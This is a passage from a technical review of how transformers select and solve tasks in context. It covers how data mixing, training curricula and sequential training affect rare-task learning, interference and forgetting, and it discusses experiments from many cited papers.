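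Suppose two tasks have shares of 95% and 5%, and each task's features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's features are then worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task, while one with room for five learns its main feature. Networks trained on the 32 tasks closely followed this rule, and training them up to ten times longer did not lower the loss.

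Huang and colleagues also withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied a concentrated batch of it, keeping its overall share constant. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. The researchers found that model size and gaps between examples had similar effects when they added two artificial tasks to the training text of language models. In the regression experiment, each task had its own output layer, so the network didn't need to select a task, and the failure to learn the rare task had to come from the solver.

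A model can still solve a task that is too rare for it to store if a general method works for that task, as in Yan and colleagues' mixtures of a few frequent tasks and many rare ones.

The share of one data source can also affect performance on another. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, analysed one layer of linear attention followed by an MLP, trained on two sources of nonlinear regression tasks. They varied the training shares but weighted both sources equally in the test, so a better score on the larger source could not hide a worse one on the smaller. The average error fell as they increased the share of the source that had less noise, or whose inputs or task weights varied mainly along one direction, and the errors on the individual sources behaved similarly.

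The MLP makes this model more flexible than linear attention alone. Demir and Doğan prove that, in the limit of large networks and datasets, the model has the same error as a simpler polynomial model. They trained the first MLP layer with a single gradient step and then fitted the last layer directly, so their analysis predicts the final error for each mixture but cannot show whether selection or solving improved first.

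### Missing solver or biased selector?

To find out why a network fails on a rare family, researchers need to measure its error at several prompt lengths, with and without the family identified. They also need to compare that error with the errors of the Bayes mixture predictor for the training shares and a specialist of the same size. The table gives the expected results on prompts from the rare family.

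| | Short prompts | Long prompts | Family supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solver and accurate prior | Error matches the mixture predictor's | Error matches the specialist's | Some improvement on short prompts |
| Biased selector | Answers lean too far towards the common family | Error falls, but needs more examples than the mixture predictor | Error matches the specialist's |
| Selector that never chooses the rare family | Answers fit the common family | Answers still fit the common family | Error matches the specialist's |
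| Missing solver | High error | High error | High error |

Long prompts alone cannot show whether a network is bad at selecting the task or bad at solving it. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that smaller networks did worse on sparse functions after training on an even mixture of sparse and dense ones, and they interpreted this as weaker selection. But the comparison included no networks of the same sizes trained only on sparse functions, so the result could equally mean that the smaller networks were worse at solving sparse functions.

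Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, show how labels could help separate the two. They trained transformers on strings from 32 equally common artificial grammars. In some training runs, half the strings began with labels describing the grammar. These networks predicted much better when the test strings also had labels, so they had learned to use the grammar's identity when it was available.

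Networks trained with labels had trouble with short prompts when tested without them. After five symbols, a network trained without labels completed strings grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with the full set of labels never did. With ten symbols, the figures were 83% and 74%. Probes for the grammar showed a similar gap, which largely closed with longer prompts. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that training with labels weakened the networks' ability to infer the grammar from little evidence.

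But the networks' average loss on the next symbol was almost identical at every position compared, including after five symbols. If one network were much worse at inferring the grammar, its predictions should also have been worse wherever the grammar mattered, so the gap in grammatical completions may have another cause. Labels help even the ideal predictor, so a benefit from labels would suggest a selection problem only if it were larger than the ideal predictor's.

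Training with labels might also create the weakness the test is meant to detect. Researchers could avoid this with activation patching, by averaging an activation over long prompts from the rare family and inserting it into a short prompt. If the network then gives the rare family's answers, it must have a solver for that family. If the patch fails, the solver may be missing, or the network may represent the family elsewhere.

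A further experiment could separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the amount of training on the rare family. One network could train for 200,000 steps with a 5% share of the rare family, and another for 20,000 steps with a 50% share. Both would see the same number of rare sequences, but the ideal prior odds against the rare family would be 19 to 1 for the first network and 1 to 1 for the second. If their errors differed on short prompts but not on long ones, the prior would be the likely cause. If the difference remained on long prompts, that would suggest that the extra training on the common family had affected the rare family's solver or left the selector unable to select it.

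## Experiments that change the order of training data

Mixing proportions determine how much of each task family a network sees, and a curriculum determines the order. Two networks trained for the same number of steps on the same families can learn different things if one sees the families in sequence and the other sees them together. Comparing such networks is relevant to task selection because telling families apart lowers the loss only if training keeps switching between them.

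### Sequential, mixed and random schedules

Bhasin and colleagues ran an early direct comparison. Their functions take a weighted sum of the inputs and apply a fixed polynomial of degree one, two or three, which gives a linear, a quadratic and a cubic family. They trained each network for 500,000 steps, using one of three schedules:

- **Sequential:** linear functions for the first third of training, quadratic functions for the second and cubic functions for the last.
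- **Mixed:** linear functions for the first third, then linear and quadratic with equal probability, then all three with equal probability.
- **Random:** all three with equal probability at every step.

The table shows each family's share of the whole training run and which families the network had learned by the end.

| Schedule | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Families learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
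| Sequential | 33% | 33% | 33% | None |
| Mixed | 61% | 28% | 11% | All three |
| Random | 33% | 33% | 33% | Linear and cubic |

Bhasin and colleagues suggest that the mixed schedule beat the random one because it gave the network stable periods to adapt to a family. But the two schedules also mixed the families in different proportions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. A fairer test would give the random schedule the same 61%, 28% and 11% shares. Chance may also have played a part, since only three of five networks trained with the mixed schedule learned quadratic functions, and the researchers report no repeat runs for the random schedule.

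They attribute the sequential schedule's failure to forgetting, which the mixed schedule reduces by continuing to include earlier families. But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because the sequential network also failed on cubic functions, the last family it trained on. The mixed network learned cubic functions with a third as many training steps on them. All five networks trained only on quadratic functions failed too, so the middle stage, which used quadratic functions, may have made it harder for the sequential network to learn anything else.

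The network trained on the mixed schedule reached about the same error on cubic functions, the hardest family, as one trained only on them, with a ninth as many cubic prompts. It did not need less training overall, since it also received eight times as many linear and quadratic prompts as cubic ones.

In a separate experiment, the three tasks used the same type of function but different input distributions. All three schedules worked, so the order of training does not always matter.

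### Later comparisons

*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of schedule with linear and quadratic functions of two numbers. Its sequential network trained on linear functions for the first half of training and quadratic functions for the second. Unlike the earlier sequential network, it ended up good at the last family it trained on, quadratic functions, but it was noticeably worse at linear functions. The mixed and random networks performed similarly on both.

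The researchers then tested prompts that switch family partway through, such as ten linear examples followed by a few quadratic examples and a quadratic query. Error generally increased with the number of linear examples. With more quadratic examples, the sequential network recovered fastest and the random network slowest. Quadratic functions made up only a quarter of the mixed network's training, compared with half of the random network's, so more training on quadratics does not explain why the mixed network recovered better.

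Slow recovery is not necessarily a fault, because no training prompt switched families. A network that has learned to infer the family from all the examples together should be influenced by the early ones.

Other comparisons show no consistent advantage in starting with easy tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on single waves for 25,000 steps, then on sums of waves for another 25,000. It generalised worse than a network that received the same kinds of function in random order, though they note that a different split might have worked better. In Deora and colleagues' regression experiment, an equal mixture of simple and complex tasks led to the same preference for the simpler solution with or without a curriculum, but training took substantially longer without one.

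*Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train language models on three families of reasoning puzzles. Training on one family after another gave lower accuracy on the weakest task than the paper's own method of joint training. The results also depended on which family came first.

### Why hard examples alone can be slow to learn from

A schedule from easy to hard should help most when the hard task is made up of easier ones. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, analysed such a case, which they call k-fold composition. The network has to follow a chain of k hops, each consisting of two lookups. The first lookup uses a hidden table that never changes, so the network must store it in its weights. The second uses a table given in the prompt, which changes every time. Each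 table is a permutation, a one-to-one rearrangement of N symbols. With hidden tables π and prompt tables σ, the answer for a starting symbol x is

f(x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

Here is an example with three symbols and two hops:

| Symbol | π₁ (hidden) | σ₁ (in the prompt) | π₂ (hidden) | σ₂ (in the prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

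Starting from 1, the first hop goes from 1 to 2 to 3, and the second goes from 3 to 1 to 3. The answer is 3.

Suppose a training example asks only for the result of the first hop, which is also 3. The prompt shows that σ₁ turns only 2 into 3, so π₁ must turn 1 into 2, which is an entry in a hidden table. The answer to the two-hop question reveals much less. It implies that π₂ produced a 1, but it doesn't show which symbol π₂ started from, because that depends on the unknown π₁.

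The problem gets worse with every hop. Suppose there are five symbols and a network has learned two of the five entries in each hidden table. On one-hop questions with random prompt tables, it answers 40% correctly, which is 20 percentage points above chance. Each additional hop divides that advantage by four, so on eight-hop questions the advantage is only about 0.001 percentage points. Partial knowledge of the tables therefore barely lowers the loss, and gradient descent gets almost no signal.

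Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that learn from averages over the data, a standard theoretical stand-in for gradient descent. If such a method sees only k-hop examples, the number of examples or the computing time it needs grows exponentially with k. A number of examples roughly proportional to kN log N contains enough information to determine the tables, so the difficulty is in finding them.

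### A staged curriculum and a mixture that imitates it

The researchers' curriculum avoids this obstacle by doubling the length of the chain at each stage. For 16 hops, the stages use chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops, and the transformer has one attention layer for each stage. The first layer learns the hidden tables, and each later layer joins two chains that the previous layer can compute. In the example above, the first layer would find that the first hop takes 1 to 3 and the second hop takes 3 to 3, and the second layer would only need to connect them.

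Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure learns every chain length in the curriculum with high probability. The number of examples their proof requires per stage grows roughly as k⁴N⁶, which is large but polynomial in k rather than exponential.

They then prove that a transformer can also learn the task from all the chain lengths at once, with a similar number of examples. At the start, every layer spreads its attention evenly over the prompt, and the resulting average gives the layer above no useful signal, so only the first layer gets a useful gradient at the first step. Once the first layer has learned the single hops, the second layer starts to get a useful gradient, and so on up the network. The layers learn in the same order as under the staged curriculum, even though the training data never changes.

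The proof relies on a simplified transformer. Its attention weights start at zero, the researchers set its value weights to a suitable pattern in advance, and training takes very large steps. The researchers also trained a more standard transformer with the Adam optimiser on chains of up to four hops. It failed when trained only on four-hop examples but learned the task from a mixture of one, two and four hops. Kim and colleagues' networks likewise learned sparse parities in a mixture but not alone, although those families did not build on one another as directly as the hops do.

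Two other papers suggest when a mixture can replace a curriculum. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on problems that need different numbers of steps. If difficulty rises smoothly across the mixture, learning progresses from easier problems to slightly harder ones, but large gaps in difficulty cause plateaus. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that a single mixture of curriculum stages was enough for a model to learn to simulate simple automata. When it could write out all its steps, the model trained on the mixture handled unfamiliar inputs better than a model trained in stages.

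These results concern how networks learn to solve tasks, not how they select which task to perform. In Wang and colleagues' theory, each chain length has its own output layer, and their standard transformer received the number of hops at the start of the prompt. The networks therefore never had to infer the chain length from examples.

### Whether selection requires mixed training

If a network trains on a long block of sequences from one family, it can treat every prompt as coming from that family. Learning to tell families apart would not lower its loss and could raise it slightly. In the example of the two biased coins, a network in the middle of a long block of the first coin does best by always predicting heads with probability 0.8. If it also allowed for the second coin, its loss would rise, mainly on the first few flips.

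This predicts that a selector between families will form only once training mixes them, or alternates between them too quickly for the weights to adapt to each in turn. A selector between tasks within a family could still form during a block of training on that family, because the active task changes from prompt to prompt. None of the schedule comparisons above measured when a selector formed, so the evidence is indirect. Gao and Gao's gate fits the prediction, since it appeared only in networks trained on data where it lowered the loss.

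Rød and colleagues' results also fit. Their sequential network was the least affected by earlier linear examples, as expected if it had never learned to use them as evidence about the function family. But the network had also trained most recently on quadratic functions and might just have been better at them.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) ran the closest test in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. They varied how long a task persisted across training steps. They then gave the trained network a prompt from a different task and checked whether its answer followed the prompt or the task it had been training on.

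In one experiment, the tasks were sine waves of varying height and phase. Networks relied on the prompt when the wave changed quickly and the examples were accurate, and on their weights when the wave hardly changed. This supports the prediction, but the method for making waves persist also made them more alike. At a persistence setting of 0.8, the update rule reduces the long-run spread of heights and phases to a third of its original size. This narrower spread would make a stored average wave a much better guess even if the waves did not persist.

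The second experiment avoided this problem. Each of 1,623 handwritten characters had a hidden label of 0 or 1, which could flip between training steps. Each prompt contained a labelled example of the character in the query. Networks again relied less on the prompt when labels rarely changed, unless the labels in the prompts were always correct. In that case, the networks kept copying them even when the labels never changed during training.

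Ku and colleagues attribute this exception to how hard each strategy is to learn. Copying a label from the prompt is easy for attention, while memorising 1,623 labels takes a long time. In a related test with nearly stable labels and only 100 characters, the network began by relying on memorised labels. A network may therefore learn to read the task from the prompt even when it doesn't need to, if that is the easiest way to get the answer. The same could be true of a selector between families, although these experiments varied only tasks of one kind.

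### Blocked and interleaved training

Psychologists distinguish blocked training, which groups similar items together, from interleaved training, which shuffles them. *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) compared the two in transformers that sorted items into two categories. Networks trained from scratch on one category at a time forgot the first category, so they ended with 50% accuracy on the training items. With shuffled items, accuracy was 98% to 100%.

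The blocks here were two halves of one task, so this comparison doesn't test selection between task families. The study also included networks that had already learned to pick up similar tasks from examples in the prompt, and varied the order of these examples separately from the order of training steps. Blocked training steps caused forgetting only when the network could not already solve the new task from its prompt. When it could, its errors were small, so training hardly changed its weights. This suggests that training order matters less once a network can identify and solve the task from context.

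A different kind of curriculum sets the order within the prompt. For instance, *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) changes how subtasks are arranged in each prompt, which affects what the network can infer from a single sequence.

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) examined the hidden units of a small network that learned two tasks, with a cue indicating which was active. Interleaved training produced many hidden units that responded to the relevant feature in only one of the tasks. Blocked training produced no such units, and the network treated the first task as if it were the second. This supports the prediction more directly, but the network was not a transformer and did not have to infer the task.

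Preventing forgetting might not be enough to produce a selector. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on datasets separately has a disadvantage beyond forgetting. In one experiment, a small image network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. The researchers saved a copy of the network after each stage and trained a simple classifier on the combined features of both copies, so nothing learned in either stage could be lost. The classifier did better than the final network alone but worse than a network trained on both datasets together. Learning a selector between task families might similarly require training on the families together, because a network can't learn what distinguishes them from either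 family alone.

Blocked training can produce separate solvers with a switch between them in a different kind of network. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained a linear network on alternating blocks of two tasks without labels. Its output was

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x

where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and c₁ and c₂ are gates. Gradient descent trained both, but the gates changed faster and the researchers added penalties that kept them bounded and discouraged negative values. After several blocks, each matrix specialised in one task, and the network adapted to a switch mainly by changing its gates. Without the faster gates and the penalties, it rewrote both matrices at every switch.

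These gates do not depend on the input. After each switch, the network has to make errors and update its gates before it can use the right matrix. A transformer trained in blocks could similarly keep a solver for each family and rely on further training to switch between them. It then could not choose the right solver from a prompt alone.

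## Training on one task after another: interference and forgetting

After training on a new task family, a network may do badly on an old one for either of two reasons. Training may have erased the old solver, or the solver may survive but no longer be used when the old task appears. This second failure, loss of access, might be expected if selection and solving are separate mechanisms, because training could then damage selection and leave the solver intact.

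Sequential training causes this kind of forgetting, but tasks can also interfere in two other settings. When a network trains on several task families at once, a weight update that helps one can harm another. Even with fixed weights, examples of one task in a prompt can distort the network's answers to a different task.

### Conflicting gradients in joint training

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on families A and B. A small training step of size η on family A changes the loss on family B by about

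−η g_A · g_B

If the gradients for tasks A and B point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and both losses fall. If they point in opposing directions, lowering the loss on A raises the loss on B. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when they conflict.

*Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) checked this approximation in a model that learned to interpret and generate images. The gradients for the two tasks tended to oppose each other. The correlation between the predicted and observed changes in loss was 0.84.

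Conflict seems to be much rarer when language models train on ordinary text. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients from six languages in a model with a billion parameters, and from six kinds of English text in a somewhat smaller one. The cosine between gradients seldom fell below −0.1 for different languages and was mostly positive for different kinds of English text, so a method that removes conflicting parts of the gradients made little difference. In reinforcement learning, however, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports frequent conflicts between chat and mathematics, more in some parts of the network than in others.

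There seem to be no published measurements of this kind for small transformers trained on unlabelled mixtures of synthetic families, and any such measurements would need careful interpretation. Suppose a network always predicts 0.5 for the two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Sequences from the first coin push the prediction up and sequences from the second push it down equally strongly, so the cosine between their gradients is −1. Learning to use the earlier flips removes most of this conflict, so a rising cosine could be a sign that the network is starting to tell which task is active.

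But some conflict between the tasks' gradients remains even in an ideal network. On the first flip, the network has no evidence about which coin is in use, so training on each coin pushes the prediction toward that coin's bias. More generally, the total gradient is zero once joint training has converged, so the gradients of two equally common families must be equal and opposite, or both zero. Strong conflict late in training may only mean that the network is correctly averaging over the possible tasks when a prompt is too short to identify the active one.

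### How to tell loss of access from erasure

If performance on the old task returns without retraining on that task, the solver must have survived and the network must have lost access to it. Researchers can test for this by changing the prompt, inserting an activation recorded before the forgetting, or undoing part of the weight change, as long as the intervention doesn't supply the answer itself. Recovery after brief retraining on the old task is weaker evidence because the retraining might have rebuilt the solver, so it needs a comparison with a network that never learned the task.

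In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used several of these tests on small transformers trained from scratch. They trained one network to count how often the letter *a* occurred in a string, among other tasks, and then trained it to count *b* in strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

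After this second stage, the network did badly at counting *a*s. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons improved its accuracy on *a* and lowered its accuracy on *b*. The researchers used the old task to choose which neurons to remove, but deleting so few was very unlikely to create the ability to count *a*s. A linear probe could also still recover the number of *a*s from the activations. The old ability had apparently survived underneath a small correction that the researchers call a wrapper.

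The retraining test gave a less dramatic result. A network that had rarely seen questions about *b* in the first stage recovered the old task in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control network that had first learned to count *b*. In language models trained on short stories, the advantage was also largest at the start. One model had learned to write plot twists and then to avoid them, and another had never seen stories with twists. Before retraining, both put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the first model used twists in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%, but after 3,000 steps the figures were 75% and 81%.

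Two features of these experiments made the first solver more likely to survive. The networks could reuse it for the second counting task, and the researchers used learning rates at most a tenth of the original one. There were more signs of damage at the higher of the two rates they tried. The prompts also named the task with special symbols, so the networks never had to infer it from examples.

### Knowledge that survives when the answers fail

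*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes performance as the sum of two parts, task alignment and underlying knowledge. A product would be a closer description, because a model that lacks either part fails.

To separate them, the researchers trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people. It then learned to answer questions about the same people (task 0), which required no new facts. Finally, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people (task 1), which required new facts.

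Within the first 150 steps of training on task 1, accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took copies of it at different checkpoints, retrained each on questions about half of the people from task 0, and tested it on the other half. The copy from step 150 of task 1 still scored close to 100% on that other half, and the copy from the end of task 1 scored 96%.

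Retraining on one group of people cannot teach a model another group's birthdays, so this is strong evidence that the stored facts survived. It is weaker evidence about the alignment, because the retraining could have repaired or rebuilt it.

At the start of training on task 1, the two tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps changed the weights within nearly the same subspace as training on task 0 had, which suggests that they undid what the model had learned in task 0. Later steps changed the weights in other directions, especially in the lower layers.

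Freezing the lower layers preserved some of the performance on task 0. Ordinary sequential training left task 0 at 11%, and the best version of freezing raised this to 44% while the model still learned task 1 almost perfectly. Mixing in a fifth of the old data raised task 0 to 77%.

This alignment is not quite task selection, because both tasks used the same kinds of question about different people and the model did not have to choose between two rules. Instead, the model failed to connect a familiar question to a stored answer.

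### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, explain how such a connection can fail and then recover without any old data. They also used invented people, but split the possible answers for each attribute, such as home town, into two halves. People in set A had answers from the first half, and people in set B had answers from the second.

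An eight-layer transformer learned both sets together, with 2,000 people in each. The researchers then trained it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of set A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** it fell quickly, well before the network had learned the new facts.
- **Recovery:** it partly returned as the network learned the new facts, although nobody from set A appeared in training.
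- **Erosion:** it then declined slowly and did not recover.

Recall of set B stayed mostly intact. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both sets declined slowly without collapsing.

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a small model of fact storage with no attention. Each fact i has a key, which stands for the question, and the network must return the right answer for it. All keys share a component μ and also have a component eᵢ of their own:

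kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

The number α sets how similar the keys are. One layer of weights turns a key into a hidden state, a normalisation step rescales that state to a fixed length, and a second layer converts it into a score for each possible answer.

The collapse begins because the keys overlap by about α, so training on one new fact changes the hidden state of every other fact in proportion to that overlap. At first, the new facts all produce a similar error, because the network spreads its predictions over both halves of the answers while every correct answer is in the second half. Their updates therefore add up and move all the old hidden states in the same direction, towards answers in the second half.

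This common shift hides the facts in set A but leaves them intact. Suppose that, for an old fact, the network gives the correct town a score of 6, another town in the first half a 3 and a town in the second half a 2. If the shift adds 7 to the score of every town in the second half, the last town rises to 9 and the network wrongly chooses it. But the correct town still scores higher than the other town in the first half, and removing the shift would restore the right answer.

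Normalisation first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. If the part of a hidden state specific to one fact has length 1 and the common shift has length 3, rescaling the whole state to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 1/√10, or 32% of its former size. Early on, this helps the network with the new facts, because their specific parts still lead to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their specific parts are useful, and a large shift weakens them. Training then reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts recoverable again.

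In the paper's equation for this process, the length s of the shift grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

σγ_shared − sγ_specific

Here σ is the length of the specific part. The two γ terms measure how much the shared direction and the specific parts favour the correct new answers over the network's current predictions. At first γ_specific is negative, so the shift grows. Later γ_shared is close to zero and γ_specific is positive, so the shift shrinks. Without normalisation the second term disappears, and in simulations the collapse was permanent.

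Erosion has a different cause. Each new fact also changes the old hidden states in small ways that differ from fact to fact. These changes accumulate throughout training, and removing the common shift doesn't undo them.

### Removing the shift

Palit and colleagues tested this account in the eight-layer transformer. At each checkpoint, they subtracted the average change in the answer scores for set A, calculated separately for each attribute. The collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. When they kept only the average change, they got a collapse and recovery, though a shallower one than in the full network.

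They then tested a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters on 422 facts it already knew. One training set described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other described real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both cases but recovered only after training on the invented people.

The theory predicts this difference. The model cannot infer a person's employer from an invented name, so it eventually has to learn each fact separately. The kind of product does help it guess the manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training does not undo the shift. But the two sets also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

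In a final test, they removed the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts in both cases, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

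All these experiments concern stored facts, not tasks that a network infers from examples. The same collapse could plausibly occur with inferred tasks, because prompts from different task families share a format and nearly all transformers include normalisation. If the new family has its own outputs, such as a new list of labels, its errors would initially push the network's predictions in the same direction, towards those outputs, on every prompt. In regression families whose outputs average zero, positive and negative errors would mostly cancel, so this type of collapse should be weaker.

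Recovery seems less likely to carry over to task families. Members of a family have a rule or structure in common, so a shared direction that favours the new family could remain useful throughout training. The old family would then stay hidden, like the facts that OLMo 2 lost when it trained on products.

### Task vectors after sequential training

*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about task selection. The researchers trained four open chat models on sequences of five language tasks, with 1,000 examples of each task. Some sequences contained only classification, some only text generation, and some both. Before and after this training, they tested the models on four unrelated benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (few-shot).

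The table gives the change in average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one sequence of each kind. The zero-shot change comes first, followed by the few-shot change.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | −4.5 / −19.6 | −3.4 / −9.5 | −3.4 / −12.9 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | +2.4 / −4.9 | −5.1 / −12.2 | +4.7 / −4.7 |
| Llama3-8b-chat | −5.2 / −8.6 | −10.7 / −16.3 | −10.2 / −12.8 |
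| Mistral-7b-instruct | −0.8 / −5.9 | −5.2 / −12.7 | −1.2 / −8.3 |

The few-shot score fell more than the zero-shot score in all 12 cases. The difference was largest for Llama2-7b-chat on the classification sequence. Before training, adding five examples to the prompt raised this model's average from 42.2 to 46.6. After training, it lowered the average from 37.7 to 27.0.

If training had erased the solvers, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts, since the benchmarks were the same. The few-shot score fell more, which suggests that the models had become worse at using examples. The training prompts described each task in words and contained no worked examples, so training did nothing to preserve that ability.

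Jiang and colleagues studied the models using task vectors, which they call function vectors. To compute a task's vector, they found the ten attention heads that did most to restore correct answers when the labels in a prompt were shuffled, averaged each head's output over normal prompts for the task, and added up the averages. As training continued, a benchmark's vector tended to move away from its original direction when the model's score on that benchmark fell and back towards it when the score recovered.

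Two interventions tested whether these changes mattered, both with the model's weights left fixed. One added the original model's vector for a benchmark to the trained model's activations, which raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, by 7.3 points on average. The other subtracted the vector for the task the model had just learned, which raised one HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

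Jiang and colleagues describe a model's prediction in the same form as the Bayes mixture predictor, with one factor for selecting the task and one for solving it. They conclude that forgetting comes mainly from a shift in the task-selection factor, and that the functions that solve the old tasks remain in the model, masked by the new ones.

The interventions support the view that forgetting is a failure of access, but the conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Training changed only the query and value weights in the attention layers and left the MLP blocks unchanged, which limited how much of a solver it could overwrite. For the first intervention, the researchers tried five layers and reported the best result, so the restoration looks larger than it would with a single layer chosen in advance. Adding a task vector also improved the original models' zero-shot answers on some tasks,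 so some of the gain may not be recovery.

Jiang and colleagues found further support by training the model with two constraints. The first penalised changes in the outputs of the ten heads, and the second kept the model's answers close to those it gave with the task vector inserted. On a slightly larger set of benchmarks, Llama2-7b-chat's few-shot score after the classification sequence was 53.2 with the constraints and 27.7 without them, compared with 54.4 originally. Protecting the task representation thus prevented most of the loss, although the second constraint may have protected other parts of the model too.

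### Other evidence from language models

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tried to restore forgotten tasks by changing only the prompt. They collected questions that a model had answered correctly before sequential training and wrongly afterwards. For each question, they searched for a meaningless string of symbols that would restore the right answer when added to the instruction. They found one for more than 90% of the questions.

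Because the search was tailored to each question and aimed at the correct answer or the start of a correct explanation, it may be able to push a model towards an answer the model could not otherwise work out. A single string that restored performance on a whole task, including questions not used in the search, would be much better evidence that the solver had survived.

Forgetting can also look nearly complete when measured by loss. *Forget About It* (2025) trained language models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on one task and then on a series of others. After 2,000 steps, the loss on the first task was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model trained on all the tasks except that one. This comparison measures how severe the forgetting was, but it can't show whether the model lost its solver for the first task or only stopped using it, because the loss would be the same in both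 cases.

### Synthetic families trained in sequence

There is little direct evidence from the setting that would best answer the question, in which a transformer is trained from scratch on one unlabelled task family after another. The networks that Bhasin and colleagues and Rød and colleagues trained sequentially did worse on earlier families, but those comparisons did not test whether the networks still contained the old solvers.

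In the closest experiment, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a linear attention model on many linear regression tasks, then on a single task with weights θ₀ so that the model could solve that task without examples. The paper tested for forgetting by giving the model examples from the opposite task, with weights −θ₀. A model that relied on its stored answer instead of the examples would be wrong on every query.

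Training all the model's weights led to low error on θ₀ but higher error on −θ₀, even when the training included prompts with examples. The error on −θ₀ was lowest when training changed only the value weights and used no such prompts. Whether a model keeps its ability to infer a task from examples can therefore depend on which weights are trained. The experiment involved only one family, so it does not show how this training affects selection between families.

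### Interference within one prompt

Tasks can interfere even when the weights do not change. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses prompts that contain examples of several regression tasks in a row. In a simplified attention layer that can use only earlier parts of the prompt, the estimate for the current task is close to the average of all the tasks so far. If the first task multiplies its input by 1 and the second by −1, an equal number of examples from each produces an estimate of 0, which is wrong for both.

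More examples reduce the random error in this average but do not remove the bias. In a 12-layer transformer, the error on later tasks rose as the number of examples per task increased to around three, then fell with more examples. As in Rød and colleagues' experiments, no training prompt had contained a switch.

They found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The prompts contained examples of classifying sentences as positive or negative, followed by examples of sorting news by topic. With one sentiment example, the model classified 93.4% of new sentences correctly. When a topic example was added after it, sentiment accuracy fell to 47.2%. With 19 examples of each task, sentiment accuracy still fell from 92.2% to 53.6%.

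The sentiment solver must have survived, because the weights never changed. The drop therefore clearly reflects a loss of access, but the selector isn't necessarily faulty. After a run of topic examples, an unlabelled sentence is more likely to need a topic label, and an ideal predictor would account for that.

### Whether loss of access implies a separate selector

A network can be unable to use a surviving solver even when no separate selector has failed. The small model of Palit and colleagues has only two layers of weights and a normalisation step, with no component that recognises whether a fact belongs to set A or set B. It lost access to A while keeping most of B, and the loss was largely reversible. A shift in hidden states, common to all the facts, was enough to cause it.

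A network can also fail to use a solver's result after the solver has computed it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a network can lose the use of a feature, meaning a piece of information encoded in its activations. The network may devote less of its capacity to the feature, or later layers may no longer read it correctly. In the second case, the old solver could still compute the right result, and repairing the later layers would restore performance without changing how the network selects a solver.

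A model could lose access to a solver even if every solver has its own check of the examples. Training on a new task family could weaken the check for one old family and leave its solver intact. This would show that checking and solving are separable for that family, but not that several families share a selector.

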